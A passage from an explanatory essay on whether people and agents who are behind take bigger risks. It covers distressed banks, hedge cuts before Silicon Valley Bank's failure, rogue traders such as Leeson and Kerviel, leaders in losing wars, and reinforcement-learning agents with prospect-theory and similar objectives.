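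Only 3% to 4% of the quarterly observations met both conditions. For banks that met them, the chance of failing within three years was 21 percentage points higher than for other banks in the earlier period and 23 points higher in the later one, when only about 2% of all banks failed within three years.

The table shows how distressed banks changed over the following year, compared with other banks at the same time. The figures for 2005–2014 leave out the additional effect of the financial crisis.

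| | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity ratio | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Total assets | −8% | −8% |
| Deposits | −9% | −9% |
| Employees | −7% | −6% |
| Dividends | down by about a quarter | down by about 30% |

An increase of 0.8 points is large for a bank with little equity. Distressed banks had an average equity ratio of 4.3% in the earlier period and 5.7% in the later one. They were also losing about 7% of their equity every quarter, so they had to raise new capital or shrink to keep that ratio from falling, and they did both. They also paid slightly lower interest on deposits, the opposite of what Benston and Kaufman had described. They lent less to their own executives, which is evidence against looting.

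Even during the 2009–2011 crisis years, distressed banks cut their assets and deposits by more than usual rather than gambling by expanding. They issued almost no new shares, and their equity ratio rose by only 0.3 points unless they received money from the government's rescue programme.

Their Z-scores also improved, more than doubling within a year in the earlier period, but this is weaker evidence of caution because a bank's Z-score can rise without its managers making safer loans. A bank with an equity ratio of 5% that earns 0.2% on its assets in each of three quarters and loses 1% in the fourth has a Z-score of about 8. If it earns 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.3% over the next four quarters and its equity ratio stays at 5%, its Z-score rises to about 64, because the bad quarter has dropped out of the calculation.

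New capital and lower dividends are harder to explain this way, and the theory predicts that owners will resist both. Most of the new equity came from the banks' parent companies. In the example, that would be like the owners putting in $5 million for shares worth $3 million. The parent companies may have thought the banks' future was worth more than the accounts implied.

Ben-David and colleagues last revised their 2019 paper in December 2025, and they still report in the abstract that distressed banks reduced their leverage and risk.

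### What the average can hide

These averages could hide a minority of banks that gambled. If one distressed bank in ten had grown by 30% while the other nine shrank by 12.6%, the average bank would still have shrunk by 8.3%. Those few banks might account for much of the insurer's losses. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks probably took more risk, and that banks can take risks that don't appear in their reports.

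The sample also leaves out savings and loan associations, where people had reported most of the gambling. It can show that ordinary commercial banks did not behave as these associations reportedly did, but it cannot show that the reports were wrong.

Banks that failed within a year of becoming distressed also drop out of the main comparison, and they might have been the gamblers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore looked at changes over a single quarter and found similar results. They also found that banks that later failed shrank even faster than other distressed banks. The failing banks' equity ratios fell sharply because of heavy losses, although most had stopped paying dividends. In the earlier period, however, they paid higher deposit rates than the distressed banks that survived. They may have been raising money for a gamble, or they may have had to pay more to keep customers.

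Another objection is that supervisors may have forced the banks to be careful. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that most American bank failures happen because a supervisor decides to close the bank. To measure the effects of supervision, they used differences in supervisors' strictness during the 2008 crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition. Stricter supervisors made banks recognise more of their losses and closed failing banks sooner. Banks under them also paid out less in dividends. A summary of this research in *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026) adds that enforcement actions restrict the risks a troubled bank can take.

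A bank under such supervision may cut its dividend because it has no choice. Ben-David and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the banks that FDICIA formally restricted, but supervisors can put pressure on a bank long before it reaches those limits. Distressed banks rebuilt their capital over 50% faster just after the law passed in 1991 than before, but the improvement had disappeared by 2005–2014. If the threat of regulation were the only thing keeping banks from gambling, they should have taken noticeably more risk before the law than long after it.

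Other studies disagree about how banks respond to losses. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that American banks tended to move into riskier assets after their share prices slumped. Bidder, Krainer and Shapiro found that banks with large losses from the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their debts. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had collapsed. About a third recovered, and these were the banks that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. A banker may therefore have a better chance of saving her bank by being careful, if she still has time.

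### Banks that dropped their hedges

The best recent evidence of gambling comes from 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly and banks' bonds lost value. A bank can protect itself with an interest-rate hedge, a contract that gains value when rates rise. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which incorporates an earlier paper by Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, examined how banks used these hedges.

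Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its bonds and other securities at the end of 2021, but only 0.4% a year later. Dropping the hedges raised the duration of its assets from 3.7 to 5.6 years, so a further rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 5.6% instead of 3.7%. Rates rose further, and the bank collapsed in March 2023.

Among publicly traded banks that reported hedges, the 25% that cut them most reduced the hedged share of their securities by about 30 percentage points. Banks with less capital, more uninsured deposits or more long-term bonds were the most vulnerable to rising interest rates, yet they tended to cut their hedges more.

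A vulnerable bank that cuts its hedging is betting that interest rates will fall. Its owners keep the profit if rates fall, but creditors and the deposit insurer bear most of the loss if they don't. Granja and colleagues only "speculate" that some banks were gambling for resurrection. The March 2024 abstract of their paper listed vulnerable banks' cuts in hedging among the main findings. The June 2025 abstract doesn't mention the cuts, although the paper still reports them.

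The banks may have had other reasons for selling their hedges. A hedge that has gained value can be sold for a profit, which helps a bank that needs to report better results. Managers may also have expected rates to fall. The banks sold positions that had gained value and kept those that had lost value, as in the disposition effect, but selling a hedge also increases a bank's risk.

Banks could also keep paper losses out of their accounts by declaring that they would hold a bond until it matured, which let them continue to record it at cost even after its market price had fallen. Banks moved almost $1 trillion of securities into this category during 2021 and 2022, and Granja and colleagues estimate that this kept about $175 billion of losses off their balance sheets. This arrangement would appeal to a manager who hates admitting a loss, but also to an unemotional one who wants to avoid attention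 from supervisors.

Deposit insurance explains less here than in the textbook account. Uninsured depositors had good reason to worry about a bank without hedges, yet the banks that relied on them most were the most likely to drop their hedges. The gamble made sense only if managers expected these depositors to be slow to notice. That expectation had some basis, since Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors have often reacted slowly to bad news, even before deposit insurance existed.

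### Risks taken before the trouble started

A bank that failed because of reckless loans may have made them when it was doing well. Correia and colleagues assembled records from 1863 to 2024 for about 37,000 American banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. In the decade before failure, a typical failing bank grew quickly and then shrank. Its losses often came after the rapid lending.

Among banks that have failed since 1959, the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying rose by about 10 percentage points in the last five years before failure, and the equity ratio fell by 8 points over the decade before failure. In many cases the bank probably made the bad loans before its managers were desperate, and those loans caused the desperation. The final accounts show bad loans and almost no capital but not which came first, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that desperate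 managers had made the loans.

Failing banks relied increasingly on expensive funding, such as time deposits and borrowing from other institutions. A bank would do this to pay for a last gamble, but also to cover its losses or replace customers who had left.

A bank in the worst 5% on both solvency and reliance on expensive funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years, and anyone could calculate this from its published accounts. Supervisors also foresaw most failures. A bank can therefore be visibly close to failure for years, which gives it time to gamble if it wants to. What it does in that time depends a lot on whether anyone intervenes.

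### Bankers who married after the law changed

Comparing healthy banks with failing ones can't isolate the effect of liability, because the banks differ in many other ways. A better test would change only how much a banker stands to lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies something close to that test in New England between 1867 and 1880.

States there introduced laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The protection applied to new marriages, so a banker who married after his state's law had less to lose personally than one in the same business who had married before it.

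The earlier example shows why this should matter. Suppose one man owns the bank with assets of $98 million and debts of $100 million, and he must cover any shortfall himself. Closing the bank costs him $2 million. The risky loan gives him a 30% chance of gaining $8 million and a 70% chance of owing $12 million, which costs him $6 million on average, so he closes the bank. If the law lets creditors take no more than $5 million from him, the loan costs him only $1.1 million on average, so he makes the loan.

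Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers married after a law reduced their liability had more debt, were slower to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had reduced liability most.

This study is the cleanest evidence that liability affects how bankers behave, though bankers chose when to marry, and those who married late may have differed in other ways. The fraudulent loans also suggest that some bankers were looting. The study covers banks in general, not just those in trouble. It shows that bankers take more risk when they have less to lose, which is the mechanism behind the textbook story, but not that they start gambling once they fall behind.

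### Preferences or incentives?

Limited liability and prospect theory both predict that a banker who has lost most of the bank's capital will want more risk, at least if she still compares her position with the bank's position before the losses. However, the average distressed commercial bank took less risk. Incentives probably held these banks back: pressure from supervisors, the value of the bank's charter, the threat of creditors leaving, and the prospect of managers losing their jobs if the bank failed. If bankers also felt an urge to win back their losses, it was not strong enough to overcome these pressures.

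The New England study also found that bankers' risk-taking changes when their liability does. The bank records can be explained without assuming that bankers also have a special attitude to losses, but they are poorly suited to detecting one. They don't show what result a manager would have seen as neither a gain nor a loss, and a bank's decisions combine the wishes of owners, managers and supervisors.

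The size of the bets might be more revealing, because limited liability gives owners no reason to want a loan that could raise the bank's assets to $100 million but no higher. A manager whose reference point is solvency would like such a loan, but so would one who just wanted to keep her job, so a researcher would also need to know what would happen to the manager if the bank closed.

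## Case histories of rogue traders and of leaders in losing wars

A rogue trader bets an employer's money without permission and, unlike a bank, decides alone. In February 1995 one such trader, Nick Leeson, destroyed Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, with his bets. An official inquiry then reconstructed what he had done.

### Leeson's hidden account

Leeson ran Barings' futures business in Singapore. A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a fixed price on a later date, so it gains or loses value as the market price moves. Barings allowed Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying contracts on one and selling matching contracts on the other. This carries little risk, because a loss on one side comes with a gain on the other. But he also controlled the office that recorded his trades, and he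 used account 88888 to hide losses from his managers.

He began, according to Caproasia (2015), after colleagues sold 20 contracts that they should have bought for a customer, which cost £20,000. The hidden loss then grew:

| Date | Hidden loss |
|---|---|
| First error, 1992 | £20,000 |
| Late 1992 | over £2 million |
| End of 1993 | about £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
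| After the closing of all positions | £927 million |

The figure for 1993 is calculated from the loss for 1994 alone, which was £185 million according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official inquiry. The cumulative loss doubled about every four months during 1994, then doubled twice in the first eight weeks of 1995.

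Barings had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had found the loss at the end of 1994. Leeson's trading after that date ruined the bank.

On 16 January 1995, according to Crime+Investigation, Nick Leeson placed a short straddle, a bet that Japanese share prices would stay roughly where they were. In a short straddle, the trader sells one option that pays the buyer if the Nikkei share index rises and another that pays if it falls. For example, a trader who collects fees worth 1,000 index points for options set at 19,000 makes money if the index finishes between 18,000 and 20,000, but loses 2,000 points if it finishes at 16,000. A short straddle is a rare-ruin bet, since it usually earns a modest profit and occasionally loses many times that amount.

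An earthquake struck Kobe the next day, and by the end of the week the Nikkei had fallen from 19,350 to 18,950. Before the earthquake, the hidden account had no net position in Nikkei futures, according to *Not Just One Man*. On 20 January Leeson bought 10,814 contracts. Selling futures would have protected him against a further fall, but buying them meant he would lose money on both the futures and the options if the index fell. Nobody is sure why he bought them, but he may have thought that investors had overreacted to the earthquake, or hoped that his purchases would push the index back up.

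Leeson was also betting that Japanese bond prices would fall. His bets on shares, bonds and calm markets sometimes offset one another, but bad news about the Japanese economy could hurt all of them at once. In the last two weeks of February all three lost money, and about a quarter of Barings' eventual losses came on a single day.

### What discovery would have cost him

Fear of discovery could explain these bets without any special attitude to losses. By January 1995 Leeson could expect dismissal and probably prison, whether the hidden loss was £208 million or £800 million. A hypothetical bet with a 5% chance of erasing the £208 million loss and a 95% chance of losing another £600 million would cost Barings about £560 million on average, but it would give Leeson a 5% chance of avoiding discovery, instead of none.

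Prospect theory alone would not make that bet attractive. Under the 1992 formula, someone who felt the bank's losses as her own would risk at most another £42 million for a 5% chance of recovering £208 million. To risk the £619 million that Leeson went on to lose by 27 February, she would need about a 75% chance of recovery. But Leeson never faced that choice all at once, and a trader who doubles up can reach a huge loss through bets that each look acceptable. We also don't know what odds he thought he had.

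Nick Leeson may have felt that he was running out of time. The Independent reported that on 5 January the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in account 88888, and that six days later it wrote to a senior Barings official. Later that month, auditors found a $75 million shortfall that trading losses could not explain. A trader who expects his employer to find a loss within weeks doesn't have time to recover it through small, careful trades.

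According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Leeson had at one point in early February won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. If he measured his losses from 1 January, he had broken even and had less reason to keep gambling. But he still had the older loss of about £200 million to hide. A trader who measured his losses from the day before the first error would have continued, and so would one who cared only about staying out of prison. Leeson may also have been unable to close such large positions without moving prices against himself.

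The threat of prison is a poor explanation for why Leeson first hid a loss. He could have reported his colleague's £20,000 mistake, and nobody would have jailed him for it. He may have been embarrassed, or he may have expected to win the money back quickly. Once he had hidden the loss, however, he had deceived his employer, and confessing would have had worse consequences. A dislike of admitting losses could therefore have led him to start the concealment, and fear of those consequences could have led him to continue it.

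Hiding the loss may also have kept Leeson from coming to terms with it. In Imas's experiments, people became less willing to bet after handing over the money they had lost. The exchanges collected cash on Leeson's losing contracts, but Barings paid it, rather than Leeson himself. By the end, Barings' funding of its Singapore business had reached twice the group's capital.

Money is another possible motive. While his hidden losses grew, Leeson reported a profit of £10 million, about 10% of Barings' annual total, and received a bonus of £130,000 on a salary of £50,000. The Independent reported that the official inquiry could not determine his motives. The governor of the Bank of England, however, called the scheme "premeditated". If that is right, Leeson was partly a fraudster who needed to keep his losses secret, much like the looting bank owners Akerlof and Romer described.

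### Sixty costly traders

Abdel-khalik (2014), in *Prospect Theory predictions in the field*, collected 60 cases of extreme risk-taking that together cost more than $140 billion, an average of $2.33 billion each. He described 14 of them in detail. Almost all the traders had doubled their bets after losing, which Abdel-khalik sees as evidence that people take more risks when they face losses.

Weak accounting controls are common to the cases in the collection. They let traders hide their losses, so many of these traders probably had as much reason as Leeson to fear discovery. All the traders were young men, which may reflect who worked on trading desks at the time as much as who takes risks. Abdel-khalik accepts that the cases are not systematic enough for the usual statistical methods.

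A desire to break even does not explain every rogue trader. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was secretly more than €2 billion down in the middle of 2007. By the end of the year he was about €1.4 billion ahead, according to the bank's own investigation. He then built up new positions worth almost €50 billion, which cost the bank €4.9 billion when it closed them in January 2008. An agent that gambles only to get back to zero would have stopped in December. Kerviel had to hide his winnings too, because they would have exposed his unauthorised trades, but that gave him no obvious reason to start betting again.

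### Leaders whom defeat would remove

Downs and Rocke start from the problem that voters can't tell whether going to war was a sensible decision, because the leader knows much more than they do about the enemy and the state of the army. Voters can see only how the war turned out. They remove leaders who lose, because if they never punished failure, a leader could start reckless wars at no personal risk.

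This rule has a drawback once a war is going badly. Suppose a leader can accept a small defeat now or fight on with a 20% chance of victory. The country gains 10 units from a victory and loses 50 in a heavy defeat.

| | Accept a small defeat | Fight on |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for the country | −20 | −38 |
| Leader's chance of keeping office | 0% | 20% |

If voters knew the odds, they would end the war. The leader fights on because voters would certainly remove her if she settled. They could solve this problem by promising to keep any leader who settles, but that would weaken the threat of removal that stops leaders from starting foolish wars. By removing leaders who settle, voters also remove some good ones who made the best decision available and were unlucky.

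Goemans added an important refinement in *War and Punishment* (2000). What matters is how much worse a large defeat would be for the leader than a small one. If she can settle now at a personal cost of s, or fight on and suffer a personal cost of B if she loses badly, she prefers to fight when:

1 − p < s / B

Here p is the chance of a victory that would bring her no penalty. This is the risk-neutral version of the break-even inequality, with the leader's fate in place of money. The penalties in the next table are invented, but they follow Goemans's reasoning about different types of government.

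| Government | Leader's cost of a small defeat | Leader's cost of a large defeat | Fights on if the chance of victory is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| Democracy | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| Mixed regime | 90 | 100 | 10% |

A dictator can suppress opposition after a small defeat, but a large one might lead his enemies to overthrow him. A democratic leader who settles may lose the next election, but she can retire safely. Mixed regimes contain several competing groups and exclude much of the population from power. Their leaders are not strong enough to suppress all opposition and can't count on a safe retirement. Even a small defeat may end in exile or prison for them, so they have little more to lose by fighting on.

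Doubling every punishment would leave the last column unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio. The type of government matters only if it changes that ratio. A democratic leader who expects voters to remove her after any defeat, and who fears nothing worse, is in the position Downs and Rocke describe and should also gamble.

### Germany's last offensives

Germany is one of Goemans's main cases. It had an elected parliament, but its government answered to the Kaiser, and Prussia, the largest state, gave richer men more voting power. By early 1918 Russia had left the war, which let Germany move troops to the west. American soldiers were arriving in France in growing numbers, so this advantage would not last. On 21 March General Ludendorff, who effectively directed the German war effort, attacked the British lines. Four more offensives followed by mid-July. The Germans took a lot of ground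 but suffered well over half a million casualties and did not defeat the Allies, who then drove them back until the armistice in November.

In Goemans's account, German leaders enlarged their war aims even as victory became less likely, because they thought only large gains could protect the regime from upheaval at home. They had seen a revolution overthrow the Russian tsar in 1917. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor in October 1918, recalled that when he asked Ludendorff what would happen if the offensive failed, Ludendorff replied that Germany would then have to perish. A leader might talk this way if he thought a compromise peace would be as bad for him as total defeat, although Max published the story years later.

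Later events also support the idea that leaders cared about who would take the blame. At the end of September, Ludendorff told the government to seek an armistice at once. He also wanted politicians from the parliamentary parties to join the government and take responsibility for the armistice. The Kaiser lost his throne and went into exile in the Netherlands.

But the offensive may not have been a bad bet for Germany, given that its leaders had ruled out a compromise. Waiting while American troops arrived would probably also have lost the war, only more slowly. Downs and Rocke's explanation requires that well-informed Germans would have preferred to offer peace, perhaps by giving up Belgium, and nobody can be sure the Allies would have accepted. Chen's model provides another reason to attack, because in it an agent near ruin gambles when its position is getting worse, even though no one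 else bears the loss.

Prospect theory, which Ransom applied to the war's offensives, also fits. If Germany's leaders compared a compromise with the victory they had promised, or with the territory they already held, it would have felt like a loss. Evidence of what the leaders feared before they attacked is more useful than the offensive itself for choosing between these explanations, and it gives some support to Goemans.

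### Carter and the hostages in Tehran

The best-known application of prospect theory to a military decision concerns the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and after months of negotiation more than 50 hostages were still held. On 24 April 1980 President Carter sent eight helicopters towards a landing site in the Iranian desert. The mission needed at least six, but three had to drop out, so the commanders called it off. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight servicemen.

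In *Prospect Theory in International Relations*, a 1992 article on the rescue mission, the political scientist Rose McDermott argued that Carter was in the loss domain because he compared his situation with the time before the embassy fell, when the hostages were free and his political standing was better. From that reference point, waiting meant accepting a loss that was getting worse. A rescue offered a chance to bring the hostages home and erase the loss, which is the kind of gamble people favour in the break-even effect.

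Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had much the same information and opposed the mission. He thought the hostages would eventually come home if the United States was patient, and he resigned over the decision. If his reference point was the existing situation, in which the hostages were alive, he would have seen a rescue as risking a loss. He could therefore have opposed the mission even if he agreed with its supporters about the odds.

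Unlike Vance, however, Carter also faced an election that November. McDermott uses Carter's falling popularity as part of the evidence that he felt he was losing, but it is equally good evidence that he feared removal, as Downs and Rocke's leader does. A president who cared only about keeping his job might have ordered the same rescue.

Jack Levy, another political scientist, objected more generally, in work including *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), that analysts often have no independent evidence of a leader's reference point and so infer it from the decision they are trying to explain. Levy also pointed out that a leader's choices rarely come with known probabilities. An analyst has to show that the leader did not simply think the risky option had the better expected result.

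A historian could compare what Carter and Vance said before April 1980 about which outcomes they would consider acceptable. Memoirs are less reliable, because authors who know how a mission ended may remember their reasons differently. Even good records may not settle the matter, since a president who calls the situation intolerable could be describing his feelings or preparing the public for a military operation.

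### Leaders' fates and marginal seats

Statistical studies can compare leaders who had more to fear from losing with leaders who had less. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) presents a model in which a leader concedes more for peace if a conflict's result has little effect on her hold on power, and if losing power would not be very dangerous. Debs and Goemans report that the model successfully predicts which types of non-democratic government become involved in wars.

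They also offer it as an explanation for why democracies seldom fight each other. War results affect democratic leaders' careers relatively little, and these leaders do relatively well after leaving office. This is evidence that personal risk affects whether leaders take their states into wars, but it is weaker evidence about whether a leader who is already losing will choose a desperate offensive.

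A change of leader during a war offers a closer test. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), Sarah Croco found that leaders responsible for their country's involvement in a war were more likely to suffer politically for a bad result than leaders who inherited it. A successor should therefore find it easier to settle, even though the military situation is the same. But prospect theory can lead to the same prediction, because a new leader may take the situation when she took office as her reference point, while the old one still uses the situation when the war began.

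*Gambling for Re-election* (Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues, 2024) studies a 2021 ballot in which members of parliament from Germany's centre-right parties effectively voted on who should lead them into the national election. The ballot was secret, but the study uses leaked information on how individual members voted. Members who faced tougher races in their own constituencies were more likely to support the riskier candidate.

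An example shows why they might. Suppose one leader would leave the party's vote unchanged, while another has an even chance of raising it by 5 percentage points or lowering it by 7. The second leader is slightly worse on average.

| Member's position before the choice of leader | Keeps seat with the steady leader | Keeps seat with the risky leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points behind | 0% | 50% |
| 4 points ahead | 100% | 50% |

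A party member who is behind prefers a risky leader, even though that leader will probably hurt the party. Langtry and colleagues suggest that this is why parties sometimes choose poor leaders when better ones are available.

The effect was modest. When a member's chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower, she was 2.9 points more likely to vote for the riskier candidate. If the relationship is linear, a member with a 40% chance of re-election would be about 14 or 15 points more likely to support him than one with a 90% chance.

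This is better evidence than a case history of a desperate leader, because it covers both members in safe seats and members at risk of losing theirs, all choosing between the same candidates at the same time. Members in marginal seats may still differ from the others in their politics or their taste for risk. The results fit a model of rational risk-taking that doesn't assume a special attitude to losses. They are also consistent with such an attitude, since a member who judges outcomes against keeping her present seat would see defeat as a loss.

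### The gamblers who won

The traders and war leaders in these histories are famous largely because they failed, so their cases may make gambling by people who are behind look more common and more disastrous than it is.

Suppose 1,000 traders have each hidden a loss of £1 million. Half confess, and the other half bet on fair coin tosses, doubling up until they recover the money or have lost six times. About 492 of these 500 gamblers recover it, and 8 end up £64 million down. Newspapers report the 8, so a researcher who collects cases of enormous hidden losses finds that every trader in the sample doubled up, even though only half of the 1,000 did. The sample also leaves out the 492 whose gambling succeeded.

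Abdel-khalik's finding that almost all of his traders doubled down is partly a result of choosing traders with enormous losses, since few people can lose a billion dollars with small stakes. The finding shows how losses become that large, but it isn't good evidence of how most traders react to a loss.

Kerviel's recovery in 2007 shows that a successful gamble can stay hidden. If he had stopped trading at the end of December, the public might never have learned that he had been €2 billion down. Leeson would also have escaped an official inquiry if he had recovered the older losses in early February along with the new ones.

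Successful gambles in war are easier to find, but historians usually remember them as bold. By December 1776, George Washington had lost New York, and many of his soldiers were due to go home at the end of the month. He crossed the icy Delaware River at night and captured most of the garrison at Trenton. Four years before Carter's mission failed, Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe in Uganda and rescued about 100 hostages. A researcher who looked only for disasters would miss both operations, though the people who ordered them were also in trouble and took large risks.

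Leaving out the gamblers who won can make a reasonable gamble look irrational. Case histories also tend to miss people who were behind and did not gamble, because a leader who accepts a small defeat and retires gets little attention, as does a trader who reports a loss on the day she makes it. Without these cases, a researcher can't tell whether people who are behind take more risks than people who are ahead.

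A sound sample would include people because they were behind at a given time, regardless of the eventual result. For wars, that means listing every leader whose side was losing at that time, then recording who settled, who escalated and how each choice turned out. Traders are harder to sample because their losses are hidden. A bank could find the losses by auditing all its accounts without warning, then review the stakes each trader had chosen since first falling behind. This would identify traders who were recovering as well as those about to ruin the bank.

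## Analysis of learning agents whose choices depend on the reward collected so far

Historians can only argue about what Carter counted as a loss, but a programmer chooses what her program maximises and what information it receives before it acts. She can also change its record of past losses and check whether its choices change.

### Why most agents ignore past reward

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, such as one game or one day of trading. An agent's accumulated return is the total reward it has collected so far in an episode. A standard agent maximises the expected total for the whole episode, which is the accumulated return plus the expected future reward. The accumulated return adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which one is best. If one action brings 3 more points on average and another 2, the first is better by one point whether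 the agent has −95 points or +95.

Past reward matters if it affects what can happen next. The agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues studied must stop when their budget reaches zero, so a small budget caps their losses. The designer of such an agent has to include the budget in the state, the information the agent receives before each action.

An agent with a curved value function needs to know its accumulated return, even if that return has no effect on what happens next. A win of 95 points brings an agent at −95 back to zero but puts an agent at zero 95 points ahead, so the same bet can be attractive to one and not to the other. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) handled this for one risk-averse objective by adding the accumulated return to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to many other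 objectives.

Dynamic programming works backward from the end of an episode, as in the earlier calculation for the agent that could double its bets six times. The ordinary version stores the average future reward for each state, while the distributional version stores the probability of every possible future reward. Adding the accumulated return to each possible future reward gives the distribution of final totals, and the designer can then apply a value function to it. If the agent discounts the future, the algorithm also has to increase an existing loss at every step, because later rewards offset less of it.

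Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the ordinary state, the time and the accumulated return are all the information an agent needs for any objective that depends only on the distribution of final totals, including cumulative prospect theory. An agent that has just fallen to −95 can therefore use the same policy as one that has been there for hours. People don't seem to choose this way, since their reference points move with time and with the prices they have seen, whereas the designer of these programs fixes the reference point.

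### Four objectives at −95

Suppose an agent has an accumulated return of −95 and one step left. It can stop, take an even bet of 10 points, or take a long shot with a 5% chance of winning 95 and a 95% chance of losing 5. All three leave it with −95 on average. The table compares them under four objectives, using the 1992 value function without probability weights.

| Objective | Stop | Even bet | Long shot | Choice |
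|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final total | −95 | −95 | −95 | Indifferent |
| Conditional value-at-risk, threshold at zero | −95 | −95 | −95 | Indifferent |
| Prospect-theory value | −123.8 | −123.7 | −123.0 | Long shot |
| Chance of reaching zero | 0% | 0% | 5% | Long shot |

Conditional value-at-risk is the average result over a worst share of episodes, such as the worst 20%. Bäuerle and Ott's method restates it in terms of shortfalls below a threshold. For example, if an agent is equally likely to finish with each whole number from 1 to 10, the worst 20% of its results are 1 and 2, which average 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the agent falls short by one point a tenth of the time, so its average shortfall is 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 20% gives 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from the threshold also gives 1.5.

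Once the threshold is fixed, the agent minimises its average shortfall. Each point below the threshold counts the same, so an agent far below it becomes risk neutral about small bets, neither avoiding nor seeking them. It would still refuse a fair bet that could carry it past the threshold, because points above the threshold don't count.

The prospect-theory agent slightly prefers the long shot, which it values the same as finishing with −94.3 for certain, an improvement of 0.7 points. With the 1992 probability weights, the agent overweights the 5% chance of recovery, so it values the long shot the same as finishing with −83.1 for certain.

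An agent that maximises its chance of reaching zero would take the long shot even if failing meant losing a million points, like the debtor for whom bold play is best. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* describes an algorithm for this kind of objective.

The algorithm in that 2025 paper adds the remaining target to the state and minimises the probability of missing it. By contrast, the agent that minimises its average shortfall would stop if either bet were even slightly worse than fair.

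An agent can have a target and still not gamble. If it minimised its average squared distance from zero, it would stop, because that average would be 9,025 for stopping, 9,125 for the even bet and 9,500 for the long shot.

A designer can also produce the prospect-theory choice in a standard agent by changing its rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, without discounting, paying the agent the change in the value of its total at each step has this effect. At −95, winning the long shot would then earn 123.8 points and losing it would cost 5.7, for an average gain of about 0.8. The agent maximises expected reward as usual, but the reward now has a reference point built into it. (Normalizing rewards during training is a separate matter.)

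### Resetting or hiding the total

Suppose the designer changes the recorded total from −95 to zero just before the last step and leaves the three options as they were.

| Objective | Stop | Even bet | Long shot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final total | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Conditional value-at-risk, threshold at zero | 0 | −5 | −4.75 | Stop |
| Prospect-theory value | 0 | −4.7 | −6.1 | Stop |
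| Chance of finishing at zero or above | 100% | 50% | 5% | Stop |

The reset has the same effect as a gambler accepting her loss, and it needs no retraining. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested this kind of control with a neural network that moved around a small grid, where one square gave 2 points and another took away 1. They trained it to finish with a total as close to zero as possible, starting from many different recorded totals. They could then control how many points the same network collected by changing only the starting total. It gained an average of 6.95 points from a starting total of −7, and lost an average of 3.96 from +4.

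Hiding the total has a different effect, because the agent must then choose the same action however much it has collected. Lepel and Barakat tested this in a two-step task. The first step added or subtracted one point at random, and the second offered three options: one point for certain, an even chance of three points or nothing, and nothing for certain. A policy that received the accumulated return did better than one that didn't, except when the utility function was exponential. In that case, past reward multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice.

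An agent can still learn to gamble when its total is hidden. Suppose the prospect-theory agent reaches the last step with either −95 or zero and can't tell which. Taking the long shot raises its value by about 0.8 if it is at −95 and lowers it by 6.1 if it is at zero. If it is at −95 in more than about 89% of episodes, its best policy is to take the long shot every time, even when it has lost nothing.

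### What trained agents did

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) presented early algorithms for training agents on this objective. These algorithms had to estimate the whole distribution of returns and allow for policies that choose at random.

An example from Lepel and Barakat shows why randomness can help. One action always earns 1 point, and the other earns 1.5 points or nothing with equal probability. The agent gives the best 10% of outcomes half of the total weight. Always taking the sure point has a value of 1, and always gambling has a value of 1.08. Gambling 20% of the time has a value of 1.19, because it turns the even bet into a 10% chance of 1.5 points, which the agent overweights.

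Lepel and Barakat also trained agents on two simple choices. In the first, the agent could take 2 points for certain or an even chance of 5 points or nothing. In the second, it could lose 2 points for certain or take an even chance of losing 5 points or nothing. The standard agent chose the option with the higher average both times, gambling for gains and accepting the sure loss. An agent with a concave exponential utility function took the certain option both times. The prospect-theory agent took the sure gain but gambled on the losses, even though the gamble lost 2.5 points on average.

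This result depends on the parameters. Lepel and Barakat used an exponent of 0.6, which makes the value function much more curved than the 1992 estimate of 0.88 does. With the 1992 value function and weights, the sure loss has a value of −4.14 and the gamble −4.21, so the agent would narrowly prefer the sure loss. The experiment confirms that training can produce the behavior written into the objective, but it doesn't test how an agent responds to earlier losses, because the agent had lost nothing before it chose.

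An agent trained this way may also chase losses less than a person with the same value function and probability weights, because training scores the whole policy from the start of the episode. The earlier agent that was $100 down would take six doublings one at a time but refuse them as a single gamble. If training compared only plans that set a maximum number of doublings in advance, the one-toss plan would score highest, and the trained agent would stop after losing that toss. To reproduce the human pattern, the designer would have to make the agent reapply its probability weights before every toss.

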